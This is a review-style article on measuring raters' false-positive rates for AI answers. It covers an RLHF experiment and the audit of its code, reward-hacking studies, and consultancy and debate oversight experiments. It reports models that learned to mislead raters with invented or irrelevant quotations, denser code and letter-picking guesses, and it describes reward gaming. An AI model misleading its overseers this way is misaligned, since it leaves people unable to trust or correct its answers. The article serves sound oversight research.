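For the task-specific reward, the error rate rose by 15.6 points and approval by 6.0. Wrong approvals rose by 10.8 points, which is half the sum of these two numbers, and wrong rejections rose by 4.8, which is half their difference. The next table shows the same calculation for all three comparisons.

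| | Change in wrong approvals | Change in wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | +11 points | +5 points |
| QuALITY, general reward | +8 points | −1 point |
| Programming | +14 points | 0 |

If the raters had only become more lenient, they would have rejected clearly fewer right answers. Wrong rejections hardly changed on programming and with the general reward, and they increased with the task-specific reward. So the raters became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and d′ must have fallen. These figures are estimates, because correctness changed slightly, and each point of change would shift both columns by half a point. Some of the extra wrong rejections may also be "not sure" verdicts on right answers.

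The calculation also explains why the approval rate rose by only 6.0 points with the task-specific reward while the false-positive rate rose by 24.1 points. Wrong approvals are only part of all judgments, and additional wrong rejections offset almost half of the increase in wrong approvals. Measuring only approval and correctness would have shown the smallest effect in the comparison where the error rate rose most.

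### How certain the rise is

A figure based on about 100 questions has a wide margin of error. Wen and colleagues state the two rates without an interval, so the one given here is a rough calculation from their percentages and not a result from their paper. It treats the verdicts before and after RLHF as two independent samples of 100. The standard error of the difference is then

√(0.410 × 0.590 / 100 + 0.651 × 0.349 / 100) ≈ 0.068, or 6.8 points.

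A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 13 points, in each direction, so the rise from 41.0% to 65.1% could plausibly be 11 to 38 points. The same calculation gives 10 to 37 points for the general reward and 5 to 32 for programming. The data are fairly strong evidence of a rise, but they leave its size uncertain and can't show whether one reward model did more harm than the other.

The best feature of the design is that both models missed the same questions, and treating the samples as independent ignores this. A paired test would use it, but would need the two verdicts on each question, which can't be recovered from the overall percentages. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, describes the standard choice for yes-or-no outcomes, McNemar's exact test. The test discards every question on which the two outcomes agree, then checks whether the remaining questions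 split more unevenly than coin tosses would.

Raters gave 41 approvals before RLHF and 65 after on the same 100 questions, so 24 more verdicts changed to approval than to rejection. The split could range from 24 changes to approval and none to rejection, up to 59 and 35. Even a split of 59 to 35 would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if RLHF had no effect. The actual split is probably between these extremes, because some wrong options look right whatever the argument, and raters would approve those both times. If 30 verdicts changed to approval and 6 to rejection, the interval for the rise would narrow to roughly 13 to 35 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing paired differences and their standard errors when comparing models, which would make it unnecessary to guess the split.

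Other features of the data make the true interval wider. QuALITY has many questions about each passage, and a confusing passage can mislead raters on several of them, so 100 questions may contain less information than 100 unrelated ones. One remedy, available in the software library *evalci* (2026), is to recalculate the result many times on random selections of whole groups, such as all the questions about one passage, instead of single questions. Verdicts by the same rater also form a group, since a credulous rater tends to approve many wrong answers.

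Wen and colleagues accounted for differences between raters by comparing each person's evaluation error rate on the two models. With the task-specific reward, 71% of raters made more errors on the trained model than on the initial one. The share was 76% with the general reward and 90% on programming, or nine of the ten students. A paired t-test, which checks whether the average change per rater differs from zero by more than chance would explain, gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049.

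These tests make it unlikely that a few gullible people produced the result, although the programming figure only just passes the usual threshold of 0.05. But they apply to the evaluation error rate, not the false-positive rate. They also can't show that the result would hold for other questions, which would require the test on question pairs.

### More than two models

The shared error subset works well for two models that are often wrong, but it shrinks quickly as models are added. If each model misses half the questions and their mistakes are unrelated, two models share errors on 250 out of 1,000 questions, and five models on only 31. Real models tend to miss the same questions, so the subset would shrink more slowly. But it would contain only questions that every model gets wrong, and the errors on those may be unlike the ones raters normally see. Adding a sixth model would also change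 the rates of the other five, because the researchers would calculate them on a different set of questions.

The method also becomes less reliable as models improve. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 20 of 1,000 questions, and two good models both answer those 20 correctly. Suppose each model also misses 10% of the other 980, and that these mistakes are unrelated. Both models would then miss only about ten of the same questions. The shared error subset would have about 30 questions, and a rater would be right to approve the answers to two-thirds of them. The Llama-2 models in this experiment made so many mistakes that faults in the key matter much less.

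A statistical model can replace the strict overlap. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, fits all the scores at once, with one term for each language model and one for each question. He uses it to compare the correctness of six models on 1,497 questions. Researchers could apply the same idea to raters' verdicts on wrong answers, so that a question that only two of the six models missed would still help compare those two.

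This approach uses more of the data but relies on stronger assumptions. It treats the questions' effects as random, and its usual form assumes they are unrelated to which model is being judged. That assumption fails in the example of hard and easy questions, because model A's errors include more easy questions than model B's. Some of the bias that the shared error subset removes could therefore remain.

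Comparing many models also produces more false alarms. Six models form 15 pairs, and even if none of the models differed, 15 independent tests at the 5% level would have a 54% chance of finding at least one difference. The *evalci* library therefore adjusts the p-values for all the pairs together, including those a researcher might not have planned to report.

### Why raters approved more wrong answers

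Raters may have made less effort with the trained models. Wen and colleagues found that raters used the full three minutes on QuALITY questions for both models, but this is weak evidence against this explanation, because a difference in effort could not appear in the times when everyone reached the limit. The programming results are more informative. Raters spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's programs and 540 on the initial model's. They also wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs, but still made more errors on them.

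To test whether any further training would have had the same effect, the researchers trained a version that was rewarded only for choosing the option in the answer key. Raters then judged its output on a random 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less than it had with the reward models. This suggests that the imperfect rewards were responsible, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

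The QuALITY control is harder to interpret, though, because the reward depended only on the chosen option, so the model had no reason to improve its arguments. The arguments were generally unconvincing, and raters often marked "not sure", which counts as disapproval. This lowers the false-positive rate without showing that raters could judge the answers any better. The programming control avoids this problem because the program is itself the answer. In that control, raters became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better.

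The raters' written reasons suggest what persuaded them. The initial model's arguments for its wrong answers were often poor. Some defended one option at the start and the other at the end, or quoted lines irrelevant to the question. After RLHF, the arguments supported one option throughout, their logical gaps were harder to see, and their quotations looked more relevant, whether the model had invented them or taken them out of context.

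One question was about redirecting money to open-access journals, which anyone can read free of charge. The correct option was that this could improve the publications overall. Both models chose the other option, that it would bring publishers more money. The initial model quoted nothing and argued that publishers could spend the subscription money they would have earned, although they would no longer receive it under open access. The trained model quoted a calculation that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the British economy, followed by more figures for Australia. The rater approved the trained model's answer and wrote that the statement and statistics in the article supported it.

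Wen and colleagues' description of this as a case of fabricated statistics is only partly right. The passage with the British figure is genuine and appears in a book on open access, but the book gives different numbers for the Australian research. The passage doesn't support the answer, because it is about the whole economy and not publishers' income. Checking whether the quotation was real would therefore not have exposed the error. The rater had to notice that it was irrelevant, which is harder to do in three minutes.

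The researchers chose such cases to illustrate the tactics and did not count how often each occurred, so the examples can't show which tactic raised the false-positive rate most. In the programming task, they found that the trained model's wrong programs were more complex and less clearly divided into parts. Raters could no longer follow the code and relied on their own simple tests, which some of these programs passed.

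After RLHF, raters on QuALITY also marked more of the wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence. Wen's team warns against reading these confidence levels as true probabilities, because they had deliberately discouraged raters from choosing "not sure". Under the programming bonuses, for example, a rater who had no idea whether a program worked would earn $5 on average by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence, and $2 by admitting to being unsure.

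Finally, the researchers tested whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity as it answers, could catch the errors the raters missed. A similar probe had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it. On the model from this experiment, the probe did little better than guessing.

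## The audit of the RLHF experiment

Chandna and colleagues planned to extend this experiment by training the model on AI feedback instead of human feedback. They first reran the original code with the general reward model and got the same pattern as the original experiment, with reward rising during training while accuracy on QuALITY fell slightly. But each run ended with a model that chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even before RLHF, the initial model in the published code chose B on 88.5% of questions, which Wen's team had not known.

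The auditors then searched the code for a cause. They published their findings in 2026 as a blog post at ICLR, the conference that had published the experiment a year earlier.

### Training without the text

During RLHF, the code gave the model only the first 482 tokens of each passage, out of about 5,000. Llama 2 accepts at most 4,096 tokens, so the passages had to be cut, but the code kept less than an eighth of what would have fit. Llama 3.1, which accepts 128,000 tokens, came out a couple of months before the experiment did.

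To find out how much the cut mattered, Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full passage, the shortened one, the question and both options. GPT-4o first had to pick the right answer from the full passage, which it did for 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions. It then had to decide whether the shortened passage was enough to determine the answer unambiguously. It classified 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions as unanswerable from the shortened passage. No person checked these classifications, but the rates are about what one would expect if the decisive evidence were equally likely to be anywhere in a passage, because the first tenth would then contain it about a tenth of the time.

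A model that knew the answer to 14% of two-option questions and guessed on the rest would be right 57% of the time. The original model was right about 52% of the time before RLHF and 50% after it, so the raters were mostly judging guesses that the model had supported with arguments.

The reward models had even less information. The task-specific one was given the question, the two options, and the model's answer and argument, but no part of the passage, either in training or when scoring the model's output. The general one also scored the QuALITY arguments without the passage. Their scores could therefore reflect whether an answer was right only through clues in the wording, but they could still reward arguments that sounded right.

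The model therefore had little chance of finding the answer and little to lose by getting it wrong. Chandna and colleagues conclude that it learned to pick a letter and invent quotations and facts to hide that it didn't know the answer. That fits what the raters saw, but Wen and colleagues report that the initial model also invented evidence, though less convincingly.

The control that rewarded the model for choosing the option in the answer key doesn't remove this problem. The model's correctness improved, which Wen and colleagues took as a sign that their RLHF code worked, and it does suggest that the learning algorithm could use a good reward. But a model given a tenth of the passage can also improve by learning which options sound right, as the 2021 model that answered QuALITY questions without any passage did.

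The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault. The code cut problem descriptions off at 384 tokens, which shortened about 30% of them in the auditors' check, and it limited the model's programs to the same length. The limit on programs might have led the model to write denser code, which people find harder to read. The auditors did not retrain this model, but they said they would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the effect. In the control run, where the reward required a program to pass every test, the false-positive rate rose much less. That run probably had the same token limits, and if it did, they can't explain why the rate rose more in the main run.

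### Retraining with full passages

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the QuALITY training for the general reward model. They made three changes:

- The model and the reward model both received the whole passage.
- Llama-3.1-8B replaced Llama-2-7B, because the older model could not take in passages of that length.
- The model had to reason before giving its answer. In the original, it gave the answer first and then defended it. The auditors also rewrote the reward model's instructions so that they asked about correctness and evidence.

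To isolate the effect of the missing text, they also ran an ablation, a test that removes one change and keeps the others. They kept the new model and the new prompts but cut the passages again and hid them from the reward model.

| | Original setup | New model and prompts, text missing | New model and prompts, full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 |
| Order | answer, then argument | reasoning, then answer | reasoning, then answer |
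| Accuracy | about 52% → 50% | little better than guessing | 49% → 72% |
| Reward rises while accuracy falls | yes | no | no |

With the full text, the model learned to answer the questions, and its answers became fairly evenly split between A and B. The training curves show a larger gain, from 36% to 70%, but part of the low start may be due to unfinished answers. Access to the passage explains most of the gain in accuracy, as the last two columns show.

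Chandna and colleagues write that the reward hacking in the original setup was "entirely due to" the missing text. Their ablation contradicts this, because the text was missing there too and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. Either the new model or the new prompts must have stopped the hacking, but the auditors did not test them separately. They argue that the original result is fragile either way, because it disappears with a different model or a modest change in the instructions.

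The new prompts may have mattered because they describe a checker that marks whether each quotation matches the story word for word, and they instruct the reward model to distrust quotations that don't. If the checker stayed on in the ablation, the reward model could penalize invented quotations without access to the story. That would have removed one of the easiest ways to write a convincing argument for a guess.

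The auditors' test for reward hacking is also narrower than the original finding, because they looked for rising reward and falling accuracy. In the original experiment, raters approved more answers while correctness barely changed. A run with rising reward and flat accuracy would therefore pass the auditors' test but could still mislead people. Finding out whether it did would require human raters, and the auditors did not repeat the human study. They also did not retrain with the task-specific reward model, although they saw no reason it would be immune. Each run took about three days on eight large graphics processors, and the group had the resources for only one run at a time.

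The false-positive rate of the repaired model is therefore unknown. Its arguments, including those for the 28% of answers that were still wrong, may have become more convincing as its answers improved. Even then, users would probably be better off. If raters approved 46.7% of the wrong answers before training and 70.2% after, as they did with the original general reward, the share of all answers that were both wrong and approved would fall from 24% to 20%, because far fewer answers would be wrong.

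### The experimenters' reply

The experimenters did not dispute what the auditors had found in the code. They answered that they had set out to study flawed supervision. They considered the experiment a "model organism", a system that researchers build with a known weakness in order to observe the consequences. They had not told the model to deceive anyone, trained it on deceptive examples, or rewarded it for deceiving people. They argued that most reward functions in use can be exploited, and that using one does not mean the developer intends the result.

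They also defended the setup as realistic. Popular reinforcement learning libraries, including the one they had used, cut long inputs. The largest AI companies may have enough computing power to train on full documents, but many others may not. A reward model without the passage represents raters who don't have time to check a long article for every answer. Judges in earlier QuALITY studies also couldn't read the whole story.

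The experimenters' best argument rests on the fact that the reward model scored answers without the passage, while the raters had the full text. After training, the raters approved the model's wrong answers more often than before, even though they could check them against the passage. If the model had learned only to please a scorer without the text, its arguments might have failed that check. The experimenters had not built this increase into the reward, and they regard it as the unintended part.

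Chandna and colleagues reply that judges in the earlier studies had other help. Some heard two advisers argue against each other, and a tool marked which quotations really came from the story. Without either, a scorer can only go by how persuasive an argument sounds. The comparison with hurried people is also too generous to the setup, because someone with three minutes can read part of the passage and look for a quotation in it, and this reward model could do neither. The task-specific model learned to imitate the verdicts of people who had no time limit.

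The auditors also complain that the paper never mentions these choices, which is slightly overstated. In an appendix table, Wen and colleagues list the task-specific reward model's inputs as the question, the options, the answer and the argument, without the passage. But the table also omits the passage from the inputs of the model being trained, which did receive part of it, so a reader could easily have taken both omissions for shorthand.

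The flaws are more serious because Wen and colleagues describe their method as "a standard RLHF pipeline" and contrast it with earlier work that "uses brittle rewards designed to be hacked". Defending the flaws as part of the design puts their experiment closer to that earlier work. The experimenters accept that intended and unintended deception lie on a spectrum, and that people may disagree about where to draw the line. Even so, a reader who wants to know what happens in ordinary training needed to know that the reward model could not see the text.

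### The measured rate and its cause

The audit affects the experiment's two claims differently. The first is that wrong answers were harder for these raters to catch after RLHF, when they approved 65.1% of them, up from 41.0% before. A bug in the training code can't change those rates, because the raters judged finished answers.

For QuALITY, the evidence now supports only a narrower version of the other claim, that ordinary RLHF caused the rise. RLHF made wrong answers more convincing when the model saw about a tenth of the text and the reward model saw none of it. This is still a useful warning, since developers do train models on tasks where the scorer lacks the information to check an answer. But it doesn't show how large the rise would be if the model and the scorer could both read the source during training. Chandna and colleagues expect the faults made the effect considerably larger.

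The auditors accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on users' reactions, a description that fits the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Their doubts concern training on the judgments of hired annotators, which the experiment was meant to represent.

The programming result is now better evidence for the causal claim than the QuALITY result, because its reward did not depend on a missing text and the auditors considered the token limits a weak explanation. However, it is based on ten students and a reward that used only the two simplest tests.

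### How a fixed letter selects the questions

The models' tendency to favor one letter also affects which questions the false-positive rate describes. The following calculation is inferred from the auditors' percentages, and neither team reports it. It assumes 2,000 two-option questions, half with A as the right answer and half with B. The initial model answers B 88.5% of the time, whichever answer is right, and the trained model always gives the same letter.

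| | Trained model always answers B | Trained model always answers A |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 885 | 115 |
| Both models right | 885 | 115 |
| Only one model right | 230 | 1,770 |

If the trained model always answers B, it is wrong on the 1,000 questions whose correct answer is A. The initial model also answers B on 885 of these, which make up the shared error subset. If the trained model always answers A, the subset consists of the 115 questions whose correct answer is B and on which the initial model answered A. In both cases, whether a question enters the subset depends on the position of the correct option and almost not at all on the question's difficulty.

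The comparison between the two models is still fair because their responses support the same wrong option on every question in the subset. If raters favor one letter, that bias affects both rates alike.

The rates therefore describe a different kind of mistake. A model that reads the passage will fail mostly where the wrong option is tempting, while a model that always answers B will fail just as often on easy questions, where a rater has a better chance of noticing. The subset no longer consists mainly of hard questions that two competent models would both miss. Raters might therefore approve a competent model's wrong answers more often than they approved these, both before and after training.

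The weighted figures could be affected more. If the trained model favored A, questions that only one model answered correctly would make up 88.5% of the total, and the estimates of approval and of the evaluation error rate would depend mainly on the 50 such questions in the sample.

The models in the human study may not have had this habit so strongly. In one example published by Wen and colleagues, both models wrongly chose B on a question about whether a fictional people called the Belphins are robots or aliens. In another, both wrongly chose A on a question about how two kinds of open-access journal differ. If the trained model had answered B 98% of the time, only about one in 380 of the models' shared errors would have been on A. The examples may come from two trained models that favored different letters, or the habit may have been weaker in the original run than in the auditors' reruns.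 Counting the letters in the 250 sampled answers would show which.

### Evidence since the audit

Nobody appears to have repeated the human study without its faults. Several other experiments are relevant to the causal claim, but the two most informative use AI judges instead of people.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained small language models on school mathematics problems, which are short enough for the model and the judge to see in full. Each model wrote answers, judged them without an answer key, and then learned to prefer the kind it had accepted. In the main experiment, the judge's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 91%, while the model's accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded the model for matching the correct answer, accuracy improved slightly and the false-positive rate did not rise. Training can therefore raise the false-positive rate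 even when the judge sees the full text.

Judges that played no part in the training also approved wrong answers more often after it. A Llama model approved 48% of the wrong answers written before training and 57% of those written after, and a Gemma model's approval rate rose from 76% to 92%. This gives some support to the experimenters' point that arguments tuned to one flawed scorer can work on others, although all these judges are language models and may share weaknesses that people lack.

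Accuracy was so low in this experiment because Zhou had prevented the model from reasoning before it answered. When the model could reason, its accuracy began at 84%, and after training the judge's approval rate was only about 9 points above the true accuracy, compared with 74 points in the main experiment. Part of the reason is that the gap between approval and accuracy can't be larger than the share of wrong answers, which is 16% for a model that is right 84% of the time. The auditors' repairs had a similar effect because they made it possible for the model to answer correctly. This limit doesn't apply to the false-positive rate, and after training the judge still approved 54% of the reasoning model's wrong answers.

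Reward hacking can also appear in a model that is usually right. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Accuracy peaked at about 73%, then fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the answer key. The judge saw each problem and solution in full and could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. Reward hacking can therefore occur when the judge is merely weaker than the model it scores. The 2024 experiment was supposed to represent this situation, but here the researchers produced it without hiding anything from the judge.

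*Machine Bullshit* (2025) comes closer to everyday chatbot use. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of a model's responses the top rating, a 48% increase. In a marketplace test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true statements chosen to mislead. These measures of how the model wrote do not show how many wrong answers a rater checking answers would have approved.

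Zhou, and separately Kenton and colleagues, still repeat the original causal claim. Their surveys of earlier work cite the 2024 experiment as showing that RLHF teaches or encourages models to mislead, and neither survey mentions the audit.

A direct test would have people judge the auditors' repaired model before and after training. It would need more questions than the original experiment because the repaired model makes fewer mistakes: the initial version is wrong on 51% of questions and the trained version on 28%. Finding 100 questions that both versions get wrong would take about 360 questions if the initial version also gets wrong every question the trained version does, or about 700 if their errors are unrelated.

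## Consultancy and debate: assigning the wrong answer on purpose

Good models make few mistakes, so experimenters must search for enough of them to measure how often raters miss them. Consultancy and debate avoid this search by assigning advisers an answer to defend. In consultancy, one adviser, a person or an AI model, reads a passage and argues for the assigned answer, which is wrong in half of the sessions. The rater can't see the passage or has little time to read it. In debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers and the rater picks one.

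Debate began as a proposal for training AI systems, which Michael and colleagues trace to a 2018 paper by Irving and others. Irving and others argued that an AI rewarded for winning debates would learn to be truthful if exposing a lie is easier than getting away with one. Michael's team designed consultancy as a comparison with no opponent. They meant it to represent the worst case of RLHF, in which raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones and the model defends both equally hard.

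### What a session measures

In consultancy, a rater approves the adviser's answer by choosing it. The false-positive rate is the share of sessions in which the rater chooses the adviser's answer, counting only sessions where the adviser was assigned the wrong one. This rate doesn't depend on how often the model errs on its own, so experimenters can measure it even for a model that is almost always right. Collecting 100 wrong answers from a model that is right 95% of the time would take about 2,000 questions, but it takes only 200 sessions if the adviser is assigned the wrong answer in half of them. An adviser can also argue both sides of each question to different raters, so that the right and wrong answers come from equally hard questions.

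Most of these studies emphasize accuracy, the share of sessions in which the rater chooses the right answer. If half of the sessions are on each side, then

accuracy = ½ + ½ × (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

An accuracy of 74% means that the approval rates for right and wrong answers are 48 percentage points apart, but it doesn't give either rate. Raters who approve 88% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones have this accuracy, and so do raters who approve 74% and 26%. Debate avoids this problem because a rater who rejects the right answer has to approve the wrong one, so the share of debates that the wrong side wins is the share of wrong verdicts.

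### Arguments for hurried readers

In the first two tests on QuALITY, both from 2022, raters had arguments for both answers and a short time to read the passage. Neither test showed that the arguments helped.

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, 14 experienced writers read the passages and wrote arguments of up to 500 characters, each with one to three short quotations. Writers earned 10 cents each time a rater chose the answer they had defended if it was right, and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend. The raters, 194 Mechanical Turk workers, had 90 seconds per question. They saw the passage alone, with both writers' quotations, or with the quotations and arguments.

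On about half of the questions, both hurried and careful readers in the original QuALITY data had found the wrong option tempting. Raters answered 68.0% of these questions correctly with the passage alone, 73.3% with the quotations added, and 71.7% with the arguments added as well. Clicking on a quotation took the rater to its place in the passage, so the quotations showed hurried readers where to look, and the arguments gave no further help. Raters were slightly more likely to choose an answer with a longer argument, and nearly a quarter of those surveyed said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

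The two writers had worked independently and had not answered each other's points, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added written counter-arguments. The study also kept only the better half of 32 raters, gave them five minutes per judgment, and let them abstain. With the passage and quotations, raters chose the right answer 74.8% of the time and the wrong one 17.1%. With the first arguments the figures were 72.8% and 20.4%, and with the counter-arguments 72.2% and 20.7%. None of these differences was statistically significant.

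Changing the incentives had a clearer effect. When the researchers gave raters an incentive to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, wrong choices fell to 13–14%, with or without arguments. Right choices also fell, by 8 to 12 percentage points.

### Hiding the passage

Michael and colleagues suspected that the earlier raters had learned more from skimming the passage than from the arguments. They hid the passage, so raters saw only what the advisers wrote and quoted. The 19 participants, who served as both advisers and raters, included 12 members of New York University's debate team and six of the researchers.

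In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations. A lone consultant got twice as much. The rater could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer, and decided when to stop. The rater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. This rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Before any deduction for extra rounds, a rater scores −1 for staying at 50%, −0.15 for putting 90% on the right answer, and −3.3 for putting 90% on the wrong one.

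Raters were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies, a barely significant difference (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, accuracy was 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy. But accuracy in these consultancies differed greatly depending on whether the adviser was assigned the right or the wrong answer.

| Consultancy | Human adviser | GPT-4 adviser |
|---|---|---|
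| Raters approve right answers | about 88% | 74% |
| Raters approve wrong answers | 40% | 13% |
| d′ | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Criterion | −0.5 | +0.2 |

The 88% is inferred from the overall accuracy, assuming that half of the sessions were on each side, and the last two rows are calculated from the rates. Raters were lenient with human consultants and strict with GPT-4, and they were somewhat better at telling GPT-4's right answers from its wrong ones. GPT-4 quoted 169 characters of new evidence per round, compared with 402 for human consultants. Michael and colleagues suggest that raters who caught GPT-4 in a clumsy lie were then sure its answer was wrong, but that GPT-4 could never quite remove their doubts when it was honest.

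The 40% comes from about 48 sessions, so sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 26% to 54%. The researchers also started the consultancies in June 2023, four months after the debates began, and did not always use the same people.

The wrong side won 40% of human consultancies but only 16% of debates. The right side lost about 12% of consultancies and 16% of debates. An opponent therefore made raters much better at rejecting wrong answers and perhaps a little worse at accepting right ones. The ten-point difference in accuracy averages these two effects, so it understates the first.

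The researchers read through about 25 sessions of each kind that had ended in a wrong verdict. In 52% of these consultancies, the rater had failed to get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In 46% of the debates, the honest adviser had missed important evidence, and in 38% the rater had overlooked a clear argument. A better honest adviser could fix the most common fault in debate, but a better dishonest adviser would worsen the most common one in consultancy.

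### More persuasive AI advisers

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used only AI advisers and tried to make them more convincing. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 candidate arguments, and a model that had not seen the story picked the one most likely to persuade. Advisers had three rounds, and every transcript had a 900-word limit.

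The 21 human raters were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two options, 78% after consultancy, and 88% after debate. Debate therefore beat consultancy with more persuasive AI advisers, an advantage Michael and colleagues had found only with human advisers. Letting the raters ask questions during a debate made no difference to their accuracy. In debates without questions, they were at least 75% confident in about two-thirds of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

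Khan and colleagues are also often cited for finding that more persuasive consultants lower accuracy. When the most persuasive argument was chosen from a larger set of candidates, consultants on both sides convinced the rater more often, but those arguing for the wrong answer gained more, so accuracy fell. In debate, more persuasive advisers raised accuracy. The rater in these comparisons was GPT-4-Turbo, not a person. The evidence from human raters is indirect, because although skilled debaters fooled Michael's raters more often than GPT-4 did, the two kinds of adviser differ in many other ways.

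The finding may also depend on the format. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained an adviser for single-turn consultancies and found that judge accuracy rose slightly as the adviser became stronger, though the trend could easily be due to chance.

The same paper helps to explain why debate works better. It added a format in which two consultants argue for opposite answers without responding to each other. The judge, again a language model, had these accuracies:

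| | One consultant | Two separate consultants | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier questions | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Harder questions | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Raters do worse in consultancy than in debate in large part because they don't hear the case for the other answer. Hearing both sides accounted for nearly all of debate's advantage on the easier questions and more than half on the harder ones, where the rest may have come from the advisers' replies to each other.

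### What a verified quotation proves

An adviser whose rater can't see the passage could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is true. Both teams therefore gave raters a way to recognize real quotations. Michael's interface highlighted them in yellow. Khan's tool compared each quotation with the text and marked it as verified if the words matched exactly and unverified otherwise. Khan's team told raters to trust only verified quotations. They say their results hold only where advisers can supply such evidence.

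The tool checks only the wording, so a genuine sentence may still be irrelevant, like the open-access statistics that misled a rater in the RLHF experiment, or a later page may contradict it. An opponent in a debate can quote that page, but a rater in consultancy has to ask for it without knowing it exists. Human consultants revealed an average of 5.8% of the story and human debaters 3.5%, so most of the text stayed hidden even in long sessions.

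Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, suspect that most of the benefit came from the quotations. They point out that in one of Khan's tests, verified quotations alone led to higher accuracy than quotations with arguments. Readers under time pressure in the 2022 study had also gained from quotations but not from arguments. Kenton's team doubt that a tool for verifying quotations would be available for the problems on which people will most need help. For example, a program can't confirm a step in a medical diagnosis by finding the same words in a text.

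In Kenton's experiments, which used only AI judges, all four judges were most accurate when they had the article and no adviser. A false-positive rate measured with the passage hidden from raters therefore applies to raters who rely entirely on the adviser. It probably overstates the rate for people who can take their time checking the source.

### Contested claims and unfamiliar science

Raters often already have opinions about public health, unlike about a science fiction story they haven't read. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. The raters judged whether claims were true, discussed them with one or two GPT-4o advisers who could cite sources, and then judged again. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in the 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to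 60.0% in the 448 consultancies.

That small change hides a large shift in how many raters agreed with the consultant. Rahman and colleagues list the results by whether the consultant was right and whether the rater agreed with it at the start. Adding up their figures gives the share who agreed before and after the conversation.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant argues for the right verdict (218 sessions) | 62% | 84% |
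| Consultant argues for the wrong verdict (230 sessions) | 39% | 63% |
| d′ | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Criterion | 0.0 | −0.7 |

The consultant persuaded about as many raters when it was wrong as when it was right. It made them more lenient but barely changed their ability to tell true claims from false ones. Accuracy showed almost no change after the conversations, even though the false-positive rate rose by 24 points. Mainstream believers were more easily misled, ending up on the consultant's side in 71% of the sessions where it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 53% for skeptics. In debate, by contrast, the share of raters with the wrong verdict fell from 37% to 30%.

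*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of biological molecules). Participants chose between two statements, read Claude Opus 4.5 arguing for one or both of them, and chose again. Claude's advantage was its knowledge, since there was no hidden passage. Each person judged only one transcript, so no one could learn from earlier sessions.

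Raters' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. Consultants argued for the right side in half of the sessions and the wrong side in the other half, so 48.8% accuracy means raters approved wrong statements about as often as right ones.

The study split 507 participants across five conditions, and the reported percentages are consistent with 92 people in the debate condition and 80 in consultancy. The debate group started about ten points lower, so part of its improvement may be due to a low starting score that arose by chance. The two groups' final accuracies differed by 9 points, which could easily happen by chance with so few people. In another condition, participants read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which was not a significant improvement. The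 study is reasonable evidence that debate helps, but weaker evidence that it helps more than consultancy.

### Assigned errors and sincere mistakes

The false-positive rate in these experiments applies to wrong answers that somebody ordered. A model's own mistakes may be easier or harder to catch.

AI models may argue less well for wrong answers they are assigned because developers train them to be honest. GPT-4's 13% success rate on the wrong side probably reflects its reluctance or inability to lie more than the raters' skill. Khan and colleagues think their models had the same handicap. They suggest that selecting persuasive arguments may have helped the wrong side more because it let the models explore deceptive approaches. When Parrish's team graded a sample of arguments by human writers, those for the right answers also scored higher.

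On the other hand, an adviser who knows the right answer knows which evidence to hide, while a model that has sincerely misread a story may quote the sentence that refutes its answer. The human consultants in Michael's study were competitive debaters trying to win, so the 40% false-positive rate may overstate how often raters would approve honest mistakes by an equally skilled adviser.

The questions also differ, because an experimenter assigns wrong answers to easy and hard questions alike, while a model's own mistakes are concentrated on the hard ones. Kenton and colleagues compared the two kinds of wrong answer using AI judges. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to answer each question, then selected the consultancies in which the assigned side matched its answer. The judges accepted wrong answers more often in these consultancies than in consultancies overall. The selection made little difference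 to how often they accepted right answers.

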